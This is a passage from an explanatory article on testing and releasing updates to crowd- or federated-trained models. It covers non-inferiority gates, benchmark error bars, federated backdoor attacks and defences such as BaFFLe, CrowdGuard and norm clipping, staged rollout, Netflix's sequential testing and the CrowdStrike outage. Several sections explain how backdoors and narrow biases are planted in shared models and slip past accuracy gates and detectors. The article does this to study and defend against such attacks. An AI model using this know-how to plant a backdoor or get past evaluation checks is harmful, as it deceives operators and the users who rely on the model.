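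These precautions protect only the average score. An update with a narrow bias that barely changes this average can pass even if its contributor doesn't know the test items.

### Requiring improvement or tolerating a small loss

An operator must also decide how to treat candidates that are about as good as the current model. If the gate requires an improvement, with a one-point tolerance, and avoids false passes, it rejects any candidate that does not measure more than a point better. A daily update that truly adds 0.2 points will nearly always fail, so the operator has to combine several days' work before testing again. But the rule also limits how many candidates can pass, because measured accuracy on a fixed test set can rise by a full point only so many times. As with the Ladder, this restricts what contributors can learn.

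The alternative is to accept a candidate that is at most slightly worse, which medical statisticians call a non-inferiority test. It allows updates that are useful for other reasons, such as lower running costs, and does not reject honest work because of a small chance dip in the score. But the permitted losses can add up. If each release may be half a point worse than its predecessor, accuracy can fall from 80 to 70 per cent over 20 releases even if every release passes the test.

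Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next generation of trials, so effectiveness declines over time.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA had already proposed letting manufacturers update approved products under a protocol agreed in advance. They scored models on sensitivity, the share of ill patients a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An acceptable update could lose up to five points on either measure but had to improve at least one. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better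 on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each proposal. Two successive updates therefore reduced both measures by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each proposal only with the last approved model, sensitivity and specificity both ended well below their starting values.

A fixed reference model prevents this. If every release must come within half a point of the original, the twentieth can be no more than half a point worse. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled trials.

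But a fixed reference does not protect later gains. A model that has improved from 80 to 88 per cent could fall to 79.5 and still pass. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for fifteen steps and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing each with the initial model gave the worst results of the policies tested and did little better than approving everything. Comparing each with the last approved model worked well in this case.

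Feng and colleagues recommend policies that require a candidate to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and these policies controlled the decline. For a single accuracy score, this means staying within half a point of the best approved version. The operator has to keep the old versions working and run them on the current test items, so it can also roll back to them.

A half-point rule also needs a measurement precise enough to enforce it. If the measurement can be off by half a point in either direction, a gate designed to avoid false passes accepts a candidate only if its measured score is at least as high as the reference's. A gate designed to avoid false failures accepts a candidate that measures up to one point worse, and the true loss could then be 1.5 points. Reducing the measurement tolerance from one point to half a point requires about four times as many labels.

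### Error bars on language-model benchmarks

Common language-model benchmarks are much smaller than these calculations require. HumanEval, a Python programming test, has 164 questions, and the mathematics test MATH has 5,000. MMLU, a widely quoted set of college-level multiple-choice questions, has 14,042, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. At a reliability of 0.9999, Hoeffding's inequality gives these tolerances:

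| Benchmark | Questions | One model (points) | 32 models, each verdict disclosed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

A test can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions provided about as much evidence as 700 independent ones.

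An operator can compensate for some of this by asking each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates the variation due to the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the variation in answers. On HumanEval, two models with about 50 per cent accuracy must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

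Evaluators have been slow to adopt even basic error bars. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that leading evaluations still ignore variation from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60 per cent too small. Reaching the claimed precision would take roughly three to six times as many independent items. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. It argues that the statistics already existed but evaluators lacked a standard, tested tool for applying them.

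Benchmarks like these would also make poor hidden tests because anyone can download them. If their questions enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce memorized answers and score above its real ability. In crowd training, a contributor could add such questions without the operator knowing. A private test set avoids this as long as the questions stay on the operator's own computers. If someone else hosts the model, testing it reveals the questions to the host.

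Even with new questions, picking the best of many scores selects partly for luck, as with the 100 equal candidates earlier. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users ask their own questions and choose between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

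Singh and colleagues also measured how training on Arena data affects a model's score. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model may have become better at what Arena users ask, but the result is poor evidence of an equal gain elsewhere. Several of the researchers disclose that they had entered their own models in the Arena. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, not allowing companies to withdraw scores, and limiting how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. The operator of a promotion gate could apply these rules to its own candidates by logging every test and counting rejected versions towards the test set's budget.

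Some researchers have instead proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people repeatedly write new questions that the latest model gets wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on these can stall after a few rounds. These questions also don't represent ordinary use, so an operator can't use the formulas above to estimate accuracy for users from a score on them. That estimate still requires the operator to collect a fresh random sample of real questions and have people label it.

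## Testing aggregated updates in federated learning, 2018 to 2022

An operator that cannot collect users' data can still test a model on it by sending the model to their devices, which score it. Google's phones were doing this by 2019, but the conditions a training task had to meet before phones could run it mostly concerned the software, not what the model would learn.

### Google's checks before training

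A task specified which local examples each phone should use, how to train on them and what to send back. To be accepted, a task needed reviewed code, passing tests, tolerable resource use and compatibility with older software, but only the tests could concern learned behaviour. Bonawitz and colleagues describe engineers writing these tests and supplying the test data and expected results, so a test might require a certain accuracy. Even then, the model had learned from stand-in data, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages.

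The compatibility check mattered because some phones ran versions of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that were many months old. About once every three months, a change in TensorFlow broke compatibility in a way that engineers could fix by converting the task.

During training, Google's automatic alerts covered system health, such as errors and memory use. For each round, the server stored summaries of the phones' quality scores, such as the mean. One measure for the keyboard model was how often its top suggestion matched the next word. It did so 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for an older model based on counts of short word sequences. A bias in how the keyboard completed one rare sentence would hardly change such a figure.

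If too few phones reported back, the server abandoned the round and returned to the earlier model. If the software managing a round crashed, the round restarted with the model from the last completed round. Bonawitz and colleagues describe no similar rule for a round that finished normally but made the model worse.

### Backdoored models with normal accuracy

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied what a few hostile participants could do to a shared model. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Others made the predictor complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose.

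The researchers measured main-task accuracy separately from backdoor accuracy, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. The backdoored models gave the planted answers, and even when the researchers planted ten sentences at once, main-task accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent, which is small compared with its ordinary variation between rounds. A gate that allows a one-point drop would have passed a model with all ten.

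An operator could instead test each contributor's model and reject any with unusually low accuracy, much as Reject On Negative Impact did with emails. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this would reject many honest contributors. They ran 100 more rounds of training on a classifier that was already 91 per cent accurate. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted a model with 10 per cent accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing among ten equally common classes. None of the 28 did so every time.

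These models failed because each participant trained intensively on an uneven mix of pictures. Someone whose pictures are mostly of ships may send back a model that calls nearly everything a ship. That model is useless alone, but averaging it with models from people who have pictures of cats and lorries can still give a good classifier. A low score for one contributor's model is therefore a poor measure of what the update adds to the combined one.

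The figure of 28 counts participants, though, not submissions. With ten participants in each round, each person submitted about ten models on average, so as few as 28 of about 1,000 submissions may have failed. An operator who banned people after one failure would lose more than a quarter of them, while one who only discarded the failed submissions might lose far less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that excluding all such contributions would have produced an inaccurate model, but they do not report measuring this. On the other hand, they ran the test late in training, when honest models resemble each other most. When they made the participants' data more uneven, more people submitted models with low accuracy.

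Combining updates with a median instead of an average limits the influence of extreme updates, but it also suppresses honest ones that differ from the majority. Without any attack, the word predictor's accuracy was 16.2 per cent with a median and 19.3 per cent with the usual average.

### BaFFLe: contributors vote on the combined model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed testing only the combined model and letting contributors run the test on their own data. Because nobody needs to see an individual update, the operator can keep using secure aggregation. In the version they settled on, a round works like this:

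1. The server combines the updates into a candidate and picks ten clients at random to check it. A client is any device or organisation that takes part.
2. Each client receives the candidate and the last 21 accepted models.
3. The client runs all of them on its own labelled data. For each class, such as "car", it calculates how often the model misses real cars and how often it wrongly calls something else a car. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model.
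4. The client calculates how much each error rate changed from one accepted model to the next. These changes show what a normal round looks like.
5. It then compares the candidate's changes with that history, using a standard measure of how far a point lies from its neighbours. If the candidate stands out more than recent accepted models did, the client votes to reject it.
6. If at least five of the ten clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and keeps the previous model.

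Scoring each class separately reduces the dilution described earlier. Suppose the error rate on cars has moved by no more than one point in each of the last 20 rounds and now rises by four. If cars make up a tenth of the pictures, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which would probably not trigger a gate, but the rise in the car error rate is clearly larger than its recent changes.

Andreina and colleagues tested whether clients could detect attacks, using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550. The CIFAR-10 attack made the classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the clients doing the checking had pictures of such cars, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on ordinary pictures. The clients still caught every attack on both datasets and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per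 cent of honest rounds.

The server also caught every attack when it ran the same check alone on its own small share of the data. But on CIFAR-10 it raised false alarms in 11 to 19 per cent of honest rounds, so the main benefit of the vote in this test was fewer false alarms. The vote also helped against an attacker who knew how the check worked. Clients and server together missed none of these attacks, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three ways of dividing the data.

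These detection rates come from only 15 attacks per setting, three in each of five runs. By the formula used for the spam filter, catching all 15 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18 per cent. The results also depended heavily on how many past models the clients looked back on. With a history of 10 changes, BaFFLe missed every FEMNIST attack. With 30, clients voting without the server missed up to 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The researchers chose 20 after comparing all three lengths on these same attacks, so, as with the first spam threshold, the results for 20 may not hold for new attacks.

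The FEMNIST attack also made the model misread a whole class of characters, which is a much broader fault than a bias towards one supplier. A client that has examples of that class can see the fault directly.

#### Honest voters and a settled model

BaFFLe requires most of the clients in a round to be honest, because hostile ones can vote to accept a bad model or reject a good one. In practice it needs more than a bare majority, because some honest clients have too little relevant data to notice a problem. In the tests against the better-informed attacker, up to half of the clients judged wrongly. If three of ten voters are hostile and half of the seven honest ones recognise the attack, there are on average 3.5 correct votes against three hostile ones. With four hostile voters, there would be only three correct votes, and the hostile voters would win. Andreina and colleagues therefore estimate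 that the method tolerates fewer than four hostile clients in ten.

The model must also be stable before the check is used, because early in training an honest update can change error rates so much that it looks like an attack. The main experiments started with a model that had reached over 90 per cent accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. In a separate test, Andreina and colleagues switched the check on at round 530 of a new training run, and it missed only one later attack. Backdoors they had planted at rounds 100 and 300 faded within a round on CIFAR-10, because the model was still changing quickly, and more slowly on FEMNIST.

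Sending the history of models to each selected client takes about 200 megabytes for a 10-megabyte model, or about 20 megabytes with compression. The uncompressed history of a 10-gigabyte language model would take 200 gigabytes, far too much for a phone.

An assistant's answers also do not fall into ten fixed classes. An operator could group questions by subject, but BaFFLe counts errors, so it would not detect the glove-supplier bias. The clients would find nothing unusual to vote against unless the update also disturbed other answers.

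### Inspecting each contributor's model

When the clients reject a candidate, the server discards the whole round's work without identifying who caused the problem. Two designs from 2022 examine the contributors' models before the server combines them.

In software engineering, differential testing means giving the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigating any differences in their outputs. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) adapts this method by treating the contributors' models as the programs.

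The server runs a few labelled pictures (20 in most of the experiments) through every model and sorts the models into two groups by their answers. It then alters the pictures slightly so that the two groups disagree more, and repeats this 20 times. Finally, it compares the distance between the groups with the spread inside the larger one. If the smaller group is far enough away, the server leaves that group's models out of the average.

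The procedure searches for inputs on which the models disagree, so it depends less on somebody thinking of the right test question. In tests with 50 contributors, one to three of them hostile, it caught every hostile model but also rejected about 4 to 9 per cent of honest ones.

The final model was usually about as accurate as one trained with ordinary averaging. But in the test with two hostile contributors, its accuracy was 84.1 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent for ordinary averaging. Results also depended heavily on the outlier rule. One existing rule missed every attack, and another rejected 23 per cent of honest models. Kim and colleagues' own rule did much better, but they developed it on the same small image tasks they used for the comparison.

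The server must be able to query each model separately, though it does not have to read the weights. Secure aggregation of the kind Google used prevents such separate queries. Small changes are also much easier to make to a picture than to a question for an assistant, because the question must still make sense. And models may disagree only because one contributor has unusual data. If an honest contributor and a hostile one both send models that differ from the rest, somebody still has to judge which difference is acceptable.

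#### CrowdGuard: inspection inside secure hardware

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets contributors inspect one another's models without being able to copy them. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor where even the computer's owner should not be able to read the data. A remote party can verify which program is running there.

In CrowdGuard, each contributor sends its encrypted model to a protected area on the server, which forwards all the models to protected areas on the contributors' machines. Each machine then runs every model on its contributor's own data. BaFFLe compares only the models' final answers, but CrowdGuard compares the outputs of every layer of the neural network. A backdoored model's intermediate calculations may differ from those of models without a backdoor, even if it gives normal answers to ordinary inputs.

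Statistical tests then look for models that differ from the rest. The program removes the most suspicious group and repeats the tests until they find nothing significant. Each contributor's machine reports a verdict on every model. The server groups similar sets of verdicts and follows the most common set in the larger group. It then averages only the models that pass, which keeps the honest contributors' work.

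In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CrowdGuard identified every hostile model and passed every honest one in nearly all settings. These included rounds in which 49 of 100 contributors were hostile, and rounds in which no two contributors had pictures of the same class. The exception was the first round of training from a random starting point. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table shows that it rejected every honest one. CrowdGuard also caught two attacks meant to cause general damage.

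The defence scored perfectly in almost every row, which is encouraging, but its designers also chose the attacks. Rieger and colleagues ran the timing tests on secure processors made by Intel, which helped to fund the work. One contributor needed about 30 seconds to check 20 models on that hardware, which is acceptable for a few hospitals that train together, the kind of group the researchers mainly had in mind. They assume that most contributors are honest and that nobody can extract data from the protected hardware, although other researchers have demonstrated such attacks.

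Rieger and colleagues also retested BaFFLe and found that it did not stop one known attack, which reached 80 per cent backdoor accuracy. They attribute this to BaFFLe's reliance on the model's final answers, which an attacker tries to keep normal. But they began the retest at round 100 of training, allowed 30 clean rounds for the history, and used a less settled model than in their other tests. Andreina and colleagues had stated that their method needs a stable model. The retest is therefore good evidence that BaFFLe is unreliable early in training, but weaker evidence about how it performs with the stable model it was designed for.

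CrowdGuard comes closer than the other designs to detecting a bias that leaves ordinary answers unchanged. But its tests used image classifiers with ten classes, where every contributor's data exercised much of what the model could do. If no contributor had questions about buying supplies, their data might not activate the parts of an assistant that the glove update changed.

### The dispute over practical risk

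Some researchers think much simpler defences are enough. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested targeted attacks on EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters, divided by writer. The attacks' success depended largely on the share of hostile participants and the complexity of the planted task. Norm clipping and "weak" differential privacy made the attacks less effective without harming the model's overall performance.

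Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an update that changes two parameters by 3 and 4 has size 5. If the limit is 2.5, the server halves both changes, to 1.5 and 2. This restricts how far any one contributor can move the model, whatever the purpose of the update. Weak differential privacy also adds random noise, but too little to provide useful privacy. Neither measure tests what the model has learned, so neither needs test questions about a particular topic, such as gloves. With secure aggregation, however, the operator would have to trust contributors to apply the limit themselves or require a cryptographic proof that they had.

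Sun and colleagues allowed honest participants to have correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker targeted, so the honest updates work against the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's job harder than in the original studies. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the subject. Thousands of keyboard users type common phrases every day, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors involving them tended to fade sooner. Few users may ask where to buy laboratory gloves, so fewer honest updates would work against a backdoor on that subject.

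The results also vary with the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced Sun and colleagues' experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST, backdoor accuracy reached about 88 per cent without a defence, while main-task accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent. Clipping and adding noise cut backdoor accuracy to 16 per cent with little effect on the main task. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left backdoor accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent for three planted tasks. On Sentiment140, a set of short messages labelled by mood, clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at about 43 per cent, and adding noise reduced it to about 35 per cent.

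Stronger limits reduce accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, on their word predictor, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoors also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. When Rieger and colleagues tried differential privacy on a classifier whose contributors had very different data, main-task accuracy fell from about 62 to 51 per cent, while backdoor accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. The EMNIST result is real, but it does not show that the same limits would protect a language model.

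*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, also argues that simple, lightweight defences give substantial protection in production systems. It concentrates on untargeted attacks, which aim to make the whole model worse, so its conclusion does not contradict the findings on backdoors. An attacker who wants to damage performance everywhere has to outweigh the honest contributors on tasks for which nearly all of them have data. Rieger and colleagues add that an operator can always recognise such an attack by the drop in the model's usefulness. Defences that work against untargeted attacks may still give no protection against an attack that biases the model towards one glove supplier.

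*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* also replied directly to Sun and colleagues' question. The "tails" are rare inputs that few honest contributors have examples of. In 2025, six years after Sun and colleagues' paper, researchers were still working out when these defences succeed. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, cites both papers, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) is subtitled *Toward a Theory of Backdoors in Federated Learning*.

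## Staged rollout and automatic rollback

A candidate update that passes every test before release can still fail with real users, who ask things no tester thought of. Software companies dealt with this problem long before anyone trained models from crowds, by giving a new version to a few users first and keeping the old one ready to restore.

### From software to models

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a software canary test as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, followed by an evaluation. In Google's experience, most incidents start with a release of new software or settings. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces the name to 1913, when the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking caged canaries into coal mines to detect dangerous gas.

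Google's central evaluation service automatically compares the canary with a control group on measures such as crash rate, and one failed check fails the whole change. The release tool then continues the rollout, reverses the change or alerts a person. Davidovič and Beyer report that the service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, each on at least five minutes of data.

Federated models go through much the same process. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard launch with manual quality checks, live A/B tests and a staged rollout. The application's owner sets the launch process, which usually doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A crowd-trained keyboard model may therefore go through the same checks as one trained entirely in-house, with no extra checks for hostile contributors.

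Models are harder to judge than ordinary software. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot, notes that a new model is rarely clearly "working" or "broken". It answers some requests better and others worse, so the operator has to check its answers to many requests. Some faults produce no errors, like the flattery that led OpenAI to reverse a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

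### The stages

Suppose an assistant answers 200,000 requests a day. A careful release might look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the candidate's answers | What the operator measures | What stops or reverses the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | Crashes, speed, cost, differences from the current model's answers | Crashes, slow answers or differences nobody can explain |
| Canary | 5% of users for one or two days | Failed requests, speed and complaints, compared with a control group | A clear rise over the control group |
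| Expansion | 10%, then 50%, with a soak period at each step | The same measures with more precision, also by region or device | Any measure outside its agreed margin |
| Full release | Everyone | The same measures against fixed limits, because no control group remains | A breach of a limit |

Rollout percentages vary. For changes to an assistant's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives 10, 50 and 100 per cent as steps after the canary. It describes the canary as a screen for catastrophic failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, because the sample is too small to show subtle changes.

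In shadow running, the system copies each request to the candidate, logs the candidate's answer and shows the user only the current model's answer. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls this the usual first step. Users are not exposed to the candidate's bad answers, but the operator doesn't learn how users would react to the candidate. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the current model's answer, so the comparison is fair only for the first reply.

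The canary needs a control group that uses the old version over the same period. Google warns against comparing the days before a release with the days after it, because usage varies, for example between weekdays and weekends. The operator must also keep the two groups' figures separate. If 5 per cent of traffic goes to a version that fails on 20 per cent of requests, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation.

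Even a control group can mislead when the data are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that operators often retrain a model because its data have shifted, and that the shift may continue during the canary or may have corrupted the new version. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test experimentally.

Soak periods are meant to expose faults that take time to appear, such as those that occur only under heavy load, on rare devices or after several days of use. A release with a two-day canary and two soak periods of two days each takes six days, while a crowd may supply a new candidate daily. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so the operator has to combine about a week of contributions into each release.

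The candidate must also stay fixed while the operator tests it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating any version that changes during its canary as a new candidate. For a crowd-trained model, updates that arrive during the canary would therefore wait for the next release.

#### Choosing a trigger

Automatic rollback needs a rule that a computer can apply. Operators commonly base this rule on response time and the share of failed requests. For AI agents, which can use other software, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool use. Google recommends no more than about a dozen measures, because each needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, and engineers ignore a system that raises many false alarms.

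Spinnaker, a release tool built by Netflix and Google, combines several measures into a score out of 100. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests 95 as a starting threshold for a pass. Good results on other measures can offset a bad result on one, so Spinnaker's documentation recommends putting critical measures in a group of their own.

Google's service learns what is normal for each system from earlier releases, so engineers don't have to set thresholds by hand. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if someone keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

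There is little public evidence on how many faults staged rollout and automatic rollback prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services. Waze was assessing its own practice, and the cloud business of Google, which owns Waze, published the estimate.

### Netflix's method for continuous monitoring

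An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm in at most about 5 per cent of comparisons between identical versions, provided that the operator runs it only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Engineers watching a canary want to check constantly because a serious fault harms users every minute, but each check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeated such tests.

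To measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms, Netflix researchers simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while Netflix's new test raised none. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) note in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* that an ordinary test, repeated without correction for long enough, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

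The new test is "anytime-valid", which means that its limit on false alarms covers every moment at which somebody might look. For each group, it estimates a curve showing the share of observations at or below each value, such as the share of films that start within one second, two seconds and so on. It then draws a band around each curve. An ordinary band extends this far above and below the estimate:

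√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

Here n is the number of observations in the group and α is the permitted chance that the true curve leaves the band. The anytime-valid band uses a formula by the statisticians Howard and Ramdas:

0.85 · √((ln(ln(e · n)) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 10,000 observations in each group and a total error chance of 5 per cent split between them, the ordinary band extends 1.5 percentage points each way and the anytime-valid band extends 2.8. The test raises an alarm when the two groups' bands stop overlapping at any value, which here requires a gap of about 5.7 points. Continuous monitoring needs nearly four times as many observations to reach the same precision as an ordinary test, but it can detect a large fault long before the ordinary test is due to end.

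#### Why the test compares whole distributions

Many earlier methods compared only averages. Suppose a new version makes 99 of every 100 films start 0.1 seconds faster and the remaining one start 9.9 seconds slower. The average is unchanged, but one viewer in a hundred waits much longer. Lindon and colleagues explain that people with slow connections already wait longest and are the most likely to leave if the delay grows.

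Comparing the whole curves also lets the developer judge the new version without having to decide how bad each delay is. If the new version has started at least as many films as the old one by every point in time, it is at least as good for anyone who thinks a longer wait is never better. The developer can test only for a change in the harmful direction or, where no direction is clearly harmful, for any difference.

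#### When the test may stop

A test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever on a good candidate. Lindon and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Once the bands are narrow enough to rule out anything larger, the test stops and accepts the candidate. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5 per cent error chance, the test takes at most about 52,000 observations per group, or just over five days at 10,000 a day.

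If an update introduces a narrow bias that affects one request in a thousand, it cannot move any point on the curve by more than 0.1 percentage points. A test with a five-point tolerance would accept the update, which is the correct result under the developer's own definition of a difference that matters.

#### Two releases that Netflix stopped

The two case studies involve changes to Netflix's viewing software. In one, the new version increased the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, at a 1 per cent error level. After 100 seconds, the estimated rise in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds, so the size of the increase was still uncertain.

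In the other case, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device. Measuring the delay would have missed this, because a film that never starts has no delay to measure. Netflix instead compared the intervals between successful starts in the two groups. Successful starts happened less often in the canary group, and the test detected the difference in 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or longer in both cases.

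The method's developers chose these two successes, and the paper doesn't report how many faults the test missed. Its method for counting events also assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable over seconds but less so over the days of monitoring that a rare device needs.

Netflix later cut the number of observations its test needed by half, on average. Lindon, Ham and colleagues adjusted each device's results for its performance before the upgrade, which removes differences that have nothing to do with the new version.

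### What complaints can reveal

Netflix found its faults in seconds because millions of people press play and a failed start is easy to record. An assistant's faults are usually less obvious, so its operator may depend on complaints. Suppose the canary handles 10,000 requests a day and users normally complain about 2.0 per cent of answers. An update that weakens the assistant's arithmetic raises this to 2.5 per cent. For a single ordinary test, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly:

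n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). The formula gives about 13,800 requests per group, which take 1.4 days to collect. During that time the fault causes about 70 extra complaints. Sending all 200,000 daily requests to the new version would have caused 1,000 extra a day.

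Now suppose the update affects only questions about where to buy laboratory gloves, which make up 0.1 per cent of requests. The canary receives ten such questions a day. If one in ten of these users notices the bias and complains, daily complaints rise from about 200 to 201, and the complaint rate rises from 2.00 to 2.01 per cent. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 14. The formula now gives about 31 million requests per group, which would take more than eight years to collect.

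| | Weaker arithmetic | Favoured glove supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate with the update | 2.5% | 2.01% |
| Extra complaints a day | 50 | 1 |
| Requests needed per group | 13,800 | 31 million |
| Time needed at 10,000 a day | 1.4 days | Over 8 years |

Counting complaints about gloves separately would make the bias much easier to detect. The complaint rate on glove questions would rise from 2 to 12 per cent, and about 100 of these questions per group, or ten days of canary traffic, would be enough to detect the change. But an operator who monitored 1,000 subjects this way would expect about 50 false alarms from an ordinary 5 per cent test. Correcting for this raises the requirement to roughly 300 questions on each subject, or a month of canary traffic. These estimates also rely on the generous assumption that users complain about one in ten biased answers.

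Live traffic solves one problem with the hidden test set, because it contains real glove questions that nobody had to think up. Shadow running on all traffic would produce 200 pairs of glove answers a day, with one answer from each model in every pair. In those pairs, the supplier's share of recommendations would jump within hours. The operator would notice the jump only if the system counted suppliers, and would have no reason to start counting based on crash rates, response times or complaints.

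### An update that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that uses a program called a sensor to look for signs of attack on customers' computers. In 2024 the company released changes in two ways. New versions of the sensor, including its machine-learning models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out smaller updates that told the sensor which new attack patterns to look for. It classed these as configuration data, not code, and released them without a staged rollout.

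At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, one of these smaller updates began to crash Windows computers. CrowdStrike reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Any Windows computer with a recent sensor that received the update in that period could crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the update format, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. In every earlier test and release, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never read the missing value, and four earlier updates of this type worked normally. The July update put a real condition in that field, so the sensor read beyond the end of its data and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the update on the assumption that the sensor would supply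 all 21 values.

The tests missed the CrowdStrike fault, just as a hidden test set misses the glove bias, because no test item exercised the affected part. In production, though, the two faults would look very different. A crashed computer stops reporting at once, so a canary release to a small share of machines would almost certainly have revealed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes.

CrowdStrike has since added a canary test for these updates, followed by release to successively larger groups. It waits and collects measurements after each step, and rolls the update back if they show a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to receive the updates. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that the updates previously did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as new software.

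An operator of a crowd-trained model could easily make the same exception, because an aggregated update is also a file of numbers that changes no code, and the operator may release one every day. Sending small or urgent updates straight to everyone saves time, but neither the size of the file nor the success of earlier updates limits the damage a bad update can do.

### Rolling back a crowd update

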